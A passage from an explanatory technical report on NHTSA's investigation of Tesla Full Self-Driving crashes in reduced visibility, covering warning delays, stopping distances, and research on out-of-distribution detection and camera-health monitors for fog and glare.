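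The second reason has some support. In the fog experiments, adding a degraded sensor made some detectors worse, though weighting sensors by reliability removed most of that harm. Musk conceded in the same messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. The editor, a persistent critic of Tesla, replied that such radar did exist.

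The argument that cameras are enough because people drive by eyesight shows at most that they can be enough where a person could see. Fog that hides a lorry from a driver also hides it from a camera. A careful driver slows down in such fog, and a car without radar has to do the same, which requires detecting the fog.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That may be right, but the document is not public and a title is weak evidence.

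### The crash in Arizona

A crash on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 led to the investigation. NHTSA dates the crash to the 28th, while Arizona police say it happened just after 5 p.m. on the 27th. According to the police account on KQED, two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of those people, 71-year-old Johna Story, who died at the scene.

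FSD was engaged. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes Story's death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation. It also reports that blinding sun glare had caused the earlier collision, so people had apparently been unable to see through the glare on that road minutes before. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

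Carmakers must report such crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. NHTSA does not say outright that the crash prompted the update, but the document that closed the first stage of its investigation refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. Tesla apparently often reported crashes late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced an audit of numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes.

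### What NHTSA alleges

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
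| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with a death | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged failure | Engineering controls do not react appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection does not detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The last row shows a change in what NHTSA is investigating. Under the 2024 wording, a car that recognised fog and then drove badly in it would have had the defect. Under the 2026 wording, the alleged defect is that, in reduced visibility, degradation detection fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A car that can't see through fog would therefore not have this defect if it detects the problem and warns the driver appropriately. NHTSA is assessing whether the warning leaves enough time to respond.

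In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the system missed the impairment or warned too late for the driver to react.

That combination is to be expected when two functions share the same cameras. If a certain fog makes the car miss a vehicle ahead 10% of the time and fail to detect the fog 10% of the time, both failures would happen together 1% of the time if they were independent. They could happen together up to 10% of the time if they had the same cause.

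According to Tesla's own analysis, the later update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. Electrek reads this as an admission that the update would not have helped in the other six. That is a fair reading, but even for the three, "affected" is a weaker claim than "prevented". NHTSA's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one.

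The nine crashes cannot show how often the system fails, because crash reports leave out drives on which it warned in time and the driver took over. In Tesla's favour, MarketBeat reported that a company representative said in April 2026 that customers had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD, which would mean roughly one known crash of this kind per billion miles. But most of those miles were presumably in clear weather, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many were not.

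The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. If the car never recognised the glare, its records may not show that glare was involved. The definition of a relevant crash in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) mentions poor visibility that the car detected or a customer alleged. The 2026 definition adds poor visibility that someone identified after the crash.

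Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the answers it had marked confidential, including its analysis of FSD's effectiveness, because competitors could use them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

### Measuring the delay

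In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For an engineer, this is the most useful public document in the case because it effectively lists what a test of degradation detection has to measure. NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue any alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages, giving up control. NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and whether the car brakes or steers before handing over.

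Tesla's figures are not public, so the numbers below are invented. They are based on a car that enters fog at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) without slowing, and a driver who brakes at 6 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured view to recognition | 2 s | 60 m | 60 m |
| Recognition to alert | 1 s | 30 m | 90 m |
| Alert to the driver braking | 2 s | 60 m | 150 m |
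| Braking to a stop | 5 s | 75 m | 225 m |

The car travels 90 m before the driver learns that anything is wrong. If a stationary car is 150 m ahead in fog with a visibility of 100 m, the driver cannot see it at the start, and the Tesla reaches it at full speed just as the driver touches the brake. (An attentive driver would notice the fog without an alert, which is what Tesla says drivers should do.)

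Under the same assumptions, an alert "immediately before the crash" makes no difference if it comes less than 2 seconds before impact. An alert 4 seconds before impact leaves 120 m. The driver travels 60 m while reacting, brakes over the remaining 60 m, and hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h instead of 108. To stop in time by braking alone, the driver needs the alert at least 4.5 seconds ahead.

A driver who has stopped paying attention will probably need more than two seconds to react. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed section of freeway in California. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though they had not confirmed that FSD was active.

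NHTSA also asks for the system's maximum detection distance, at which it can tell that something is there, and its maximum classification distance, at which it can tell what the thing is. It asks for both in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For fog, Tesla must also give the density at which each figure holds.

Classification distance gives a way to say what "degraded" should mean. A car that needs time t to react and brakes at rate a stops from speed v within

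d = v·t + v²/(2a)

If d is greater than the distance at which the system can recognise a stationary car, the system is going too fast for what it can see. With braking at 6 m/s² as before, the highest safe speeds are:

| Classification distance | Car brakes by itself (t = 0.5 s) | Driver has to take over (t = 3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 108 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 21 km/h |

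The same fog can therefore be harmless in a town and dangerous on a motorway. A detector that uses the image but not the car's speed will warn either too often in town or too late on the motorway. The right-hand column also gives a reason to slow down as soon as the view worsens, before it is certain that the system has to hand over control, because a lower speed shortens every distance in the calculation.

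NHTSA asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise, a request that is harder to answer than the others. Tesla can list those it has found in testing, but that list by definition excludes Holland Michel's "known unknowns".

### Too many warnings or too few

In its July letter, NHTSA names two versions of the function, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many images Tesla used for training and testing, how many of them show fog, glare or dust, what the decision threshold is, and how many correct and incorrect results of each kind there were. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

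False warnings give a manufacturer a strong reason to raise the detector's threshold. Suppose a car drives for 1,000 hours and its cameras are badly degraded for 10 of them. A sensitive detector that catches 95% of the degraded time and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would be on for about 29 hours, two thirds of them false. A stricter detector that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.2% would be on for about 9 hours, only a fifth of them false. Drivers would much prefer the stricter one, but it misses 3 hours of degraded driving instead of half an hour.

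A manufacturer can also make an alert milder without changing the threshold that triggers it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. If most of the alerts were false, the change might be defensible, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. But without a chime, drivers will notice the alert only if they are looking at the screen, and the drivers who most need it are probably looking elsewhere.

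Drivers' beliefs about the system affect how they respond. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. They include a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla tells drivers in its manuals and on its website that they must supervise at all times, but someone who believes the posts has no reason to treat fog as a cue to take over. NHTSA had already told Tesla that its social media conflicted with its instructions, in a May 2024 email that the agency attached to its first information request.

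### Tesla's answers

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claimed that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could well help with glare, because processing for display compresses a huge range of brightness into a small one, and details near the sun can be lost in that step even though the sensor recorded them. It would not help where the light has already pushed the sensor to its maximum reading.

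Fog is a different problem because photons arrive at random, and no counting method removes that randomness. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons on average, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. In the earlier example of a dark coat against a pale wall, 100 m of fog left both at a brightness of about 197, with a difference of 1.2. Random variation of 1% in a single pixel is about 2, which is larger than that difference, even with a perfect sensor. Averaging over many pixels would help, as it does with any camera. The claim that NHTSA cites is about glare, and no public evidence shows a similar gain in fog.

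A year later, Tesla executives said that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles and that recent software had stricter requirements for how clearly a camera sees. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* quotes them as saying that FSD is now unavailable in a car whose camera cannot see clearly because of a build-up of residue. This is a sensible use of abstention, but residue is easier to handle than fog or low sun. Residue stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves, and the car can often check for it before the driver switches FSD on. A fog bank or a low sun around a bend appears when the car is already moving at speed, too late for the system to refuse to start.

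Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of owners on 21 November 2026, with a wide release due in December. In the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better handling of speed in bad weather, but does not mention degradation detection. If the car now slows down earlier in fog, that alone could prevent crashes, for the reasons in the table of safe speeds. But Tesla also says that driver monitoring is less strict in the profiles for faster driving, which could lengthen drivers' response time to an alert.

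The figure of 25 is weak evidence about performance in fog. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü points out in *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* that Tesla has not explained how it calculated the figure. Even if it is correct, it is an average over all conditions. A 25-fold improvement leaves 4% of the earlier interventions. If poor visibility had accounted for 2% of the earlier interventions, all of those could remain and would now make up half the total. The figure also leaves out dangers that drivers did not notice, because they did not intervene.

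### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes and on "Radar Saves Us". The answers on delays and on performance in fog were still due in August.

By 5 December 2026 NHTSA had announced no decision. It has raised concerns about degradation detection but has not found it defective, and it is still examining six more recent crashes that may be related. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, as a Reuters report in Carrier Management notes, or NHTSA can close it without one. On 4 December NHTSA rejected a recall petition over a different alleged fault, sudden acceleration, and attributed those incidents to driver error, as Teslarati reports in *Tesla gets a big win regarding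 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*.

### Stopping in the fog

A system can also err by being too cautious. In 2023, driverless Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco fog and blocked traffic. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they still had to determine when visibility was too poor to continue.

If the cars' sensors still gave a good enough picture, the stops were unnecessary. If not, the cars were right to stop, but not in a traffic lane, where a stationary car is a hazard in fog. A car with a driver can hand over within seconds, while an empty one has to see well enough to find somewhere to pull over. Waymo's error delayed people, whereas a missed warning at motorway speed can kill someone, so it makes sense to accept a fair number of unnecessary stops to avoid one missed warning. How many depends on the road, because a needless stop on a fast motorway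 is also dangerous.

With a driver-assistance system such as FSD, NHTSA treats the driver as responsible for using it only in the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), so the driver has to notice when the fog is too thick. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that the United States had no federal regulations specifically for cars that drive themselves, only general safety rules and state regulations.

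UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and does not apply in the United States, is more specific. It requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, the car normally has to keep driving safely for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop on its own. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time, so in thick fog it has to detect the fog and slow down while its sensors still have enough range for it to drive.

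## Methods for detecting unfamiliar input

Tesla keeps most details of its degradation detection confidential, but researchers have published dozens of methods for the wider problem of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Many work on a classifier that has already been trained. They calculate an OOD score from the network's outputs or internal signals and flag the input when the score crosses a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) compares about 40 methods on the same images, and its benchmark is still in use in 2026.

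The main test uses classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The familiar images are 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the unfamiliar ones come from five collections of things outside those categories. The two hard collections are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from related categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that people checked by hand. The three easier collections contain plants, textures, and assorted web photographs. This version tests only for new kinds of object. A second version, the full-spectrum test, includes changed conditions such as fog.

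### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence. It relies on the tendency of networks to give lower confidence to images that resemble nothing in their training set. The method requires almost no extra computation, but it misses every unfamiliar input that the network labels with high confidence.

The energy score goes back to the raw scores o_1 to o_K, before softmax:

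E(x) = −log[exp(o_1) + … + exp(o_K)]

High raw scores give a low energy, which counts as familiar. Take two inputs to a network with three categories:

| Raw scores | Highest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 90.9% | −3.1 |
| 13, 10, 10 | 90.9% | −13.1 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it cannot distinguish the two inputs, while the energy differs by 10. *ETran* (2023) sets out how the two are related:

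log(highest probability) = o_max + E(x)

Here o_max is the highest raw score. Familiar inputs tend to have a high o_max and a low E, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a detector could use. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a familiar image and a picture of a house number have nearly the same confidence (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

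The energy score can be unreliable because the usual training loss depends only on differences between scores, so training does not directly teach a network to give familiar images a low energy. Networks tend to do so anyway, but degraded images may not fit the pattern. If fog weakens the internal signals, as Kang and colleagues found for other unfamiliar inputs, the raw scores probably shrink and the energy rises, correctly marking the image as less familiar. Extreme brightening could instead lower the energy. In the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the scores grow in magnitude without limit as the pixel values grow. If the highest score becomes more and more positive, the energy keeps falling and the image counts as increasingly familiar.

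### Distances between internal features

Other methods use the network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the scores. An engineer runs the training images through the network and records the average features μ_c of each category, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary around those averages. For a new image with features z, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is

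d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25.

The formula assumes that the features of every category form an oval cloud of the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by comparing the new image directly with the training images. It scales every list of features to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

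r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

Using the k-th nearest example, with k above 1, prevents a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. The scaling discards the overall strength of the signal, so an image washed out by fog would look normal if its features shrank but kept their proportions.

### Results on new kinds of object

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Random guessing gives 50%. The other common measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at 95% detection, and papers define it in two ways. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images and measure the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. The studies quoted below set it to accept 95% of the familiar images and measure the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted.

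These are AUROC scores from OpenOOD. The last column is for a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ImageNet, hard | ImageNet, easier | CIFAR-10, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 |

ASH discards the weaker features before it calculates the energy. It had the best scores of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The choice of network matters just as much. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH averages 45.4 on a small vision transformer, which is worse than guessing, while plain softmax reaches 82.5. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that as classifier accuracy rose, detection first improved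 and then got worse.

The best methods have improved since 2023, mainly on the easier images. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a method that splits an image into parts and checks whether the categories predicted for those parts normally occur together. With DINOv2, a network that Meta first trained on unlabelled images, the method averages 87.8 over the five collections. It accepts only 10% of the unfamiliar plant images as familiar, but 78% of the SSB-hard images.

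*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder test, using 655 mislabelled photographs found in ImageNet's own validation set. They show things outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". No combination of classifier and detector achieved an FPR@95 below 51%. Most other test collections come from different sources than ImageNet, so a detector may partly respond to differences in photographic style. These 655 images were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, which removes that clue.

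Mahalanobis distance also performs much better now than in the table. Scaling the features to length 1 before computing the distance makes a large difference, and a Mahalanobis-based score was the best choice for six of eight conventional classifiers in tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues.

### Familiar objects under changed conditions

The full-spectrum test adds three sets of images to the familiar side: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, a collection of drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A detector has to accept all of these and still flag the new kinds of object. AUROC drops sharply:

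| Method and network | Images | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet-50 (Zhang and colleagues) | Hard | 76.0 | 60.8 |
| Energy, vision transformer (Dai and colleagues) | All five collections | 82.0 | 67.5 |
| Co-occurrence, DINOv2 (Dai and colleagues) | All five collections | 87.8 | 77.4 |

Existing scores therefore depend on an image's appearance as well as its content. The effect of fog on these scores is unclear from the results, because only about 670 of the added images are foggy.

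Training on altered images helps somewhat. One method trains on mixtures of differently altered copies of the same photograph. It raised full-spectrum AUROC on the hard images from 61.2 to 69.7 when combined with a score based on stored feature patterns.

Zhang and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that a system that declines to answer whenever it flags an image loses the benefit of a classifier that can cope with blur. Both points hold for mild changes. But ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on the standard familiar images to 54% on the enlarged set, so a detector that passed the test perfectly would accept many images that the classifier gets wrong.

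Other researchers count the same kind of image as one the detector should flag. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this for ImageNet-C, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does it for drawings and sketches. A detector that ignores fog would do well on the full-spectrum test but badly on the 2026 paper's test.

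In a car, the system should flag fog only when the classifier no longer works in it. In Fauzan and Surya's study, Qwen3-VL-2B was still reliable at 62 m visibility but mostly wrong at 8 m, so the system should start flagging fog somewhere between those distances. That point would be different for another classifier, or for objects further away. Testers could measure this directly by labelling each image according to whether the classifier got it right, instead of whether it was foggy.

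A single threshold may not be enough to distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones in degraded conditions. An unknown object in clear air and a familiar car in light fog could have the same energy or the same distance from the training images. No threshold on that score could then flag the object and accept the car, which is a reason to monitor the conditions separately from the content of the image.

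### The argument that these methods answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach of using a classifier's features or outputs to detect unfamiliar input is mistaken, and that a better score will not fix it. A classifier learns only what separates its own categories. Distance methods test whether an image produces unusual features, and output-based methods test whether the network's output is uncertain between known categories. Neither tests whether the image comes from a different source than the training data, which the classifier was not trained to determine.

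In the simplest example, a network is trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It did not have to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so it maps dogs to almost the same place as cats in its feature space, and Mahalanobis distance detects dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Useful features may also be present but hard to pick out. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular unfamiliar collection. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. They also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector cannot be trained this way because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar images it will receive. Even the oracle made mistakes on the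 hard images, and Li and colleagues treat those errors as unavoidable for any method that uses the same features.

Output-based scores do not separate uncertainty about which label is right from unfamiliarity of the input. A familiar photograph that shows several ImageNet objects gets low confidence because more than one label is right, while striped textures get high confidence although they belong to no category. Across 14 models, the output-based methods had an average FPR@95 above 60%.

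The usual remedies did not remove the problem. Performance improved only slowly as networks got bigger. Training a network to give low-confidence outputs on a set of strange images cut its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%, a serious loss for a system that has to work in light fog. Adding a category for "anything else" helped only when the strange images in training resembled those in the test.

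Results from 2026 support the diagnosis. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors with a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar input. Over 19 settings, that classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. *MOOD* (2026) found both of the failures that Li and colleagues identified in a very different field, predicting the properties of materials. In two of its five tasks, the features contained some information that the detectors failed to use. In the other three, even a trained classifier did no better than chance.

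Benchmark mistakes could also explain poor scores. In one case Balachandran found, a detector scored 0.326 on a set of documents, far below chance, because the supposedly new category was in the network's training data. After Balachandran removed that category and retrained the network, the detector scored 0.911. But of the 24 standard pairs of datasets Balachandran checked, only one triggered the warning for this mistake, and that pair was naturally hard. Such mistakes therefore probably don't explain Li and colleagues' results.

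However, the oracle is a less reliable benchmark than it looks. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear formula to the features in much the same way. On ImageNet, the formula scored 98.9 on new images from the collection used for fitting, but 91.7 on a collection it had never seen. A score that needed no unfamiliar images reached 89.1. On CIFAR-100, the formula fell from 94.5 to 74.7, below the 80.8 of the score without fitting. The formula had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Li and colleagues tested their oracle on the collections it was trained on, so much of the gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors may be impossible for any detector to close, in which case existing methods are better than the comparison suggests. Lee and Kang's result also supports the claim that the best features for one kind of unfamiliar input do not carry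 over to another.

A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar can still be useful if it usually separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. An FPR@95 of 10% on unfamiliar plants is useful, so calling the approach fundamentally flawed goes too far for practical purposes. The criticism is still a reason not to rely on the score for kinds of input it hasn't been tested on.

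Li and colleagues point out that designers try to make a classifier give the same answers in fog as in clear air, and the better they succeed, the less anyone can learn about the fog from those answers. Li and colleagues also say that an extra category for unfamiliar input can't realistically cover everything a car might meet, because each strange object is different. Fog is a better candidate because it follows a known formula and looks much the same everywhere, so an engineer can train or design a monitor specifically for it.

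### Monitors for fog, dirt and disagreement

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes checks on the data's distribution from checks on the operating conditions. Visibility is one such condition, which airports measure with instruments that send light through the air or record how much light the air scatters. Those readings also serve as the reference for camera methods. Visibility is hard to estimate from a single image. In a comparison cited by *AIR-VIEW* (2025), a dataset of aviation weather images, the best off-the-shelf network was right 52% of the time.

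A moving car has more information because it can view the same object from different distances. Suppose a wall with a brightness of 100 stands in fog with a brightness of 200. In the standard fog model, with the 100 m visibility used earlier, the wall appears 14 units darker than the fog at 50 m and 38 units darker at 25 m. The attenuation coefficient is then ln(38/14)/25, or about 0.04 per metre, so the car can calculate the visibility without knowing the wall's true brightness. In *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, Ding and Mota (2025) estimate the fog model's parameters from pairs of cameras and keep updating them, since real fog is often patchy. They also recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog for testing.

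A blocked lens leaves traces in the image, such as an area without texture. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a deliberately narrow monitor for surveillance cameras that checks for a loss of texture and for sudden changes in brightness. On one public dataset, it caught 66.7% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others. It gave no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. That is encouraging, but a monitor averaging one false alarm every three hours would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in nine hours. Dirt is also hard to label. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) notes that annotators can give the same smear different severity ratings.

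A system can detect unfamiliar input by comparing the outputs of several sensors or programs, without needing a definition of fog or dirt. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car in which a voting step discards any model whose output differs strongly from the others, and a separate path without AI serves as a fallback. Voting fails when most of the models make the same mistake, and it may then discard the one that is right. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports critical scenes in which all its models missed the same object.

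Thick fog can also make the monitor less reliable. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a driving model that plans a path and explains it in words, with a monitor that treated changes in the explanation as a sign that the path had gone wrong. The monitor caught 76.5% of the failures in light fog and 60.0% in heavy fog, while its false alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. These figures are optimistic because the monitor could compare each foggy image with a clean copy.

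### A monitor for camera health

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, tested whether a dedicated monitor warns earlier than an OOD score. A small network looks at a single image and estimates the severity s_i, from 0 to 1, of twelve problems, including fog, glare, noise and a blocked lens. A health index combines them:

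H = (1 − s_1)^a_1 × (1 − s_2)^a_2 × … × (1 − s_12)^a_12

The exponents a_i weight each problem, with 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens. Fog of severity 0.5 alone gives H = 0.41, and a blocked lens of the same severity gives 0.28. Because the index multiplies its terms, one severe problem is enough to make it low, whereas an average could hide that problem.

Aher trained the monitor on road scenes with artificial damage, then increased the severity of the damage in steps of 0.1 until a separate object detector had lost 20% of its accuracy. The lead is the difference between the severity at which H first fell below 0.8, triggering the monitor's warning, and the severity at which the detector reached that 20% loss.

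| Signal | Average lead | Correlation with the detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Health index | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Distance from clean images in feature space | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| The detector's own confidence | No warning before failure | 0.90 |

For fog, the lead was 0.50. The detector's confidence followed its accuracy quite closely, so a higher confidence threshold might have produced a warning in time. The health index also warned about all five problems that never reduced the detector's accuracy by 20%. Those warnings would be needless if the aim is to predict failure.

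The time gained from a lead in severity depends on the car's speed and how quickly the fog thickens along its path. If a car drives into a fog bank that thickens steadily from nothing to full severity over 120 m, a lead of 0.5 corresponds to 60 m, or 2 seconds at 30 metres per second.

Without further training, the monitor recognised the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each category) of 84.2%. Aher does not report how often it gives false warnings on real roads in clear weather, and whether drivers could trust it depends largely on that rate.

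### How many warnings are correct

Suppose fog is present 2% of the time, and a monitor correctly flags 95% of foggy hours and wrongly flags 5% of clear ones. In 1,000 hours of driving, 20 are foggy, and the monitor flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 clear hours, so only 19 of its 68 warnings, about 28%, are correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than detecting the fog that the monitor misses. Even if the monitor caught every foggy hour, only 29% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught no more fog than it does now but had a false-alarm rate of 1%, 66% of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, 95% would be.

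FPR@95 does not show this problem. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs wrongly flags the other 5%, the same false-alarm rate as in the example. Dai and colleagues' best method has an average FPR@95 of 39%, so it catches 61% of the unfamiliar images. If 2% of the images in use were unfamiliar, about 20% of its warnings would be correct. With the full-spectrum FPR@95 of 56%, about 15% would be correct.

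The base rate also depends on place and season. On autumn mornings in a river valley, fog might be present 30% of the time, and 89% of the same monitor's warnings would then be correct. A system that receives weather reports could therefore use a lower threshold when fog is likely.

### Combining readings over time

Fog lasts for minutes but many false alarms last for a single frame, so a monitor can filter out many of them by warning only when at least three of five readings indicate fog. If the errors are independent, this rule lowers the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.12% and raises the detection rate from 95% to 99.9%, and 95% of warnings are correct.

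Errors in successive frames are seldom independent, though. A pale sky, a snowy field or a smear on the lens can fool the monitor five times in a row. In the table below, some share of both the false alarms and the missed fog comes from causes that affect all five readings alike:

| Share of errors with a lasting cause | False alarms | Fog detected | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 99.9% | 95% |
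| Half | 2.5% | 97.5% | 44% |
| Four fifths | 4.0% | 96.0% | 33% |
| All | 5.0% | 95.0% | 28% |

Taking more readings does not remove this limit. If n readings have noise of standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

If the errors in any two readings have a correlation of 0.3, averaging a hundred readings reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.8, compared with ten if the errors were independent. No number of readings can reduce it below 0.55 times the noise of a single reading. A second monitor that fails for different reasons, such as a radar or a weather report, can help more than another hundred frames from the same camera.

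*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) applies smoothing over time to a vehicle that uses lidar to find its position in smoke. A network learns what normal lidar data look like, and the system switches to radar when the data deviate from this persistently rather than briefly. In one tunnel, dense smoke stopped new lidar measurements from arriving, and the system kept using old ones. A separate check caught this failure by switching to radar when the latest measurement was more than 1.5 seconds old.

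Waiting for more readings also delays the warning. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres between the first and last of five readings taken a tenth of a second apart, but the errors in those readings will be similar. Spacing the readings a second apart makes their errors more independent but increases the distance to 120 metres.

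## Setting confidence thresholds for each weather condition

Once a monitor has identified fog, one simple response is to keep the same detector and change its confidence threshold. Fog tends to lower the scores of real cars and pedestrians, so a threshold chosen in clear weather discards more of them. A lower threshold recovers some of them but usually produces more false detections.

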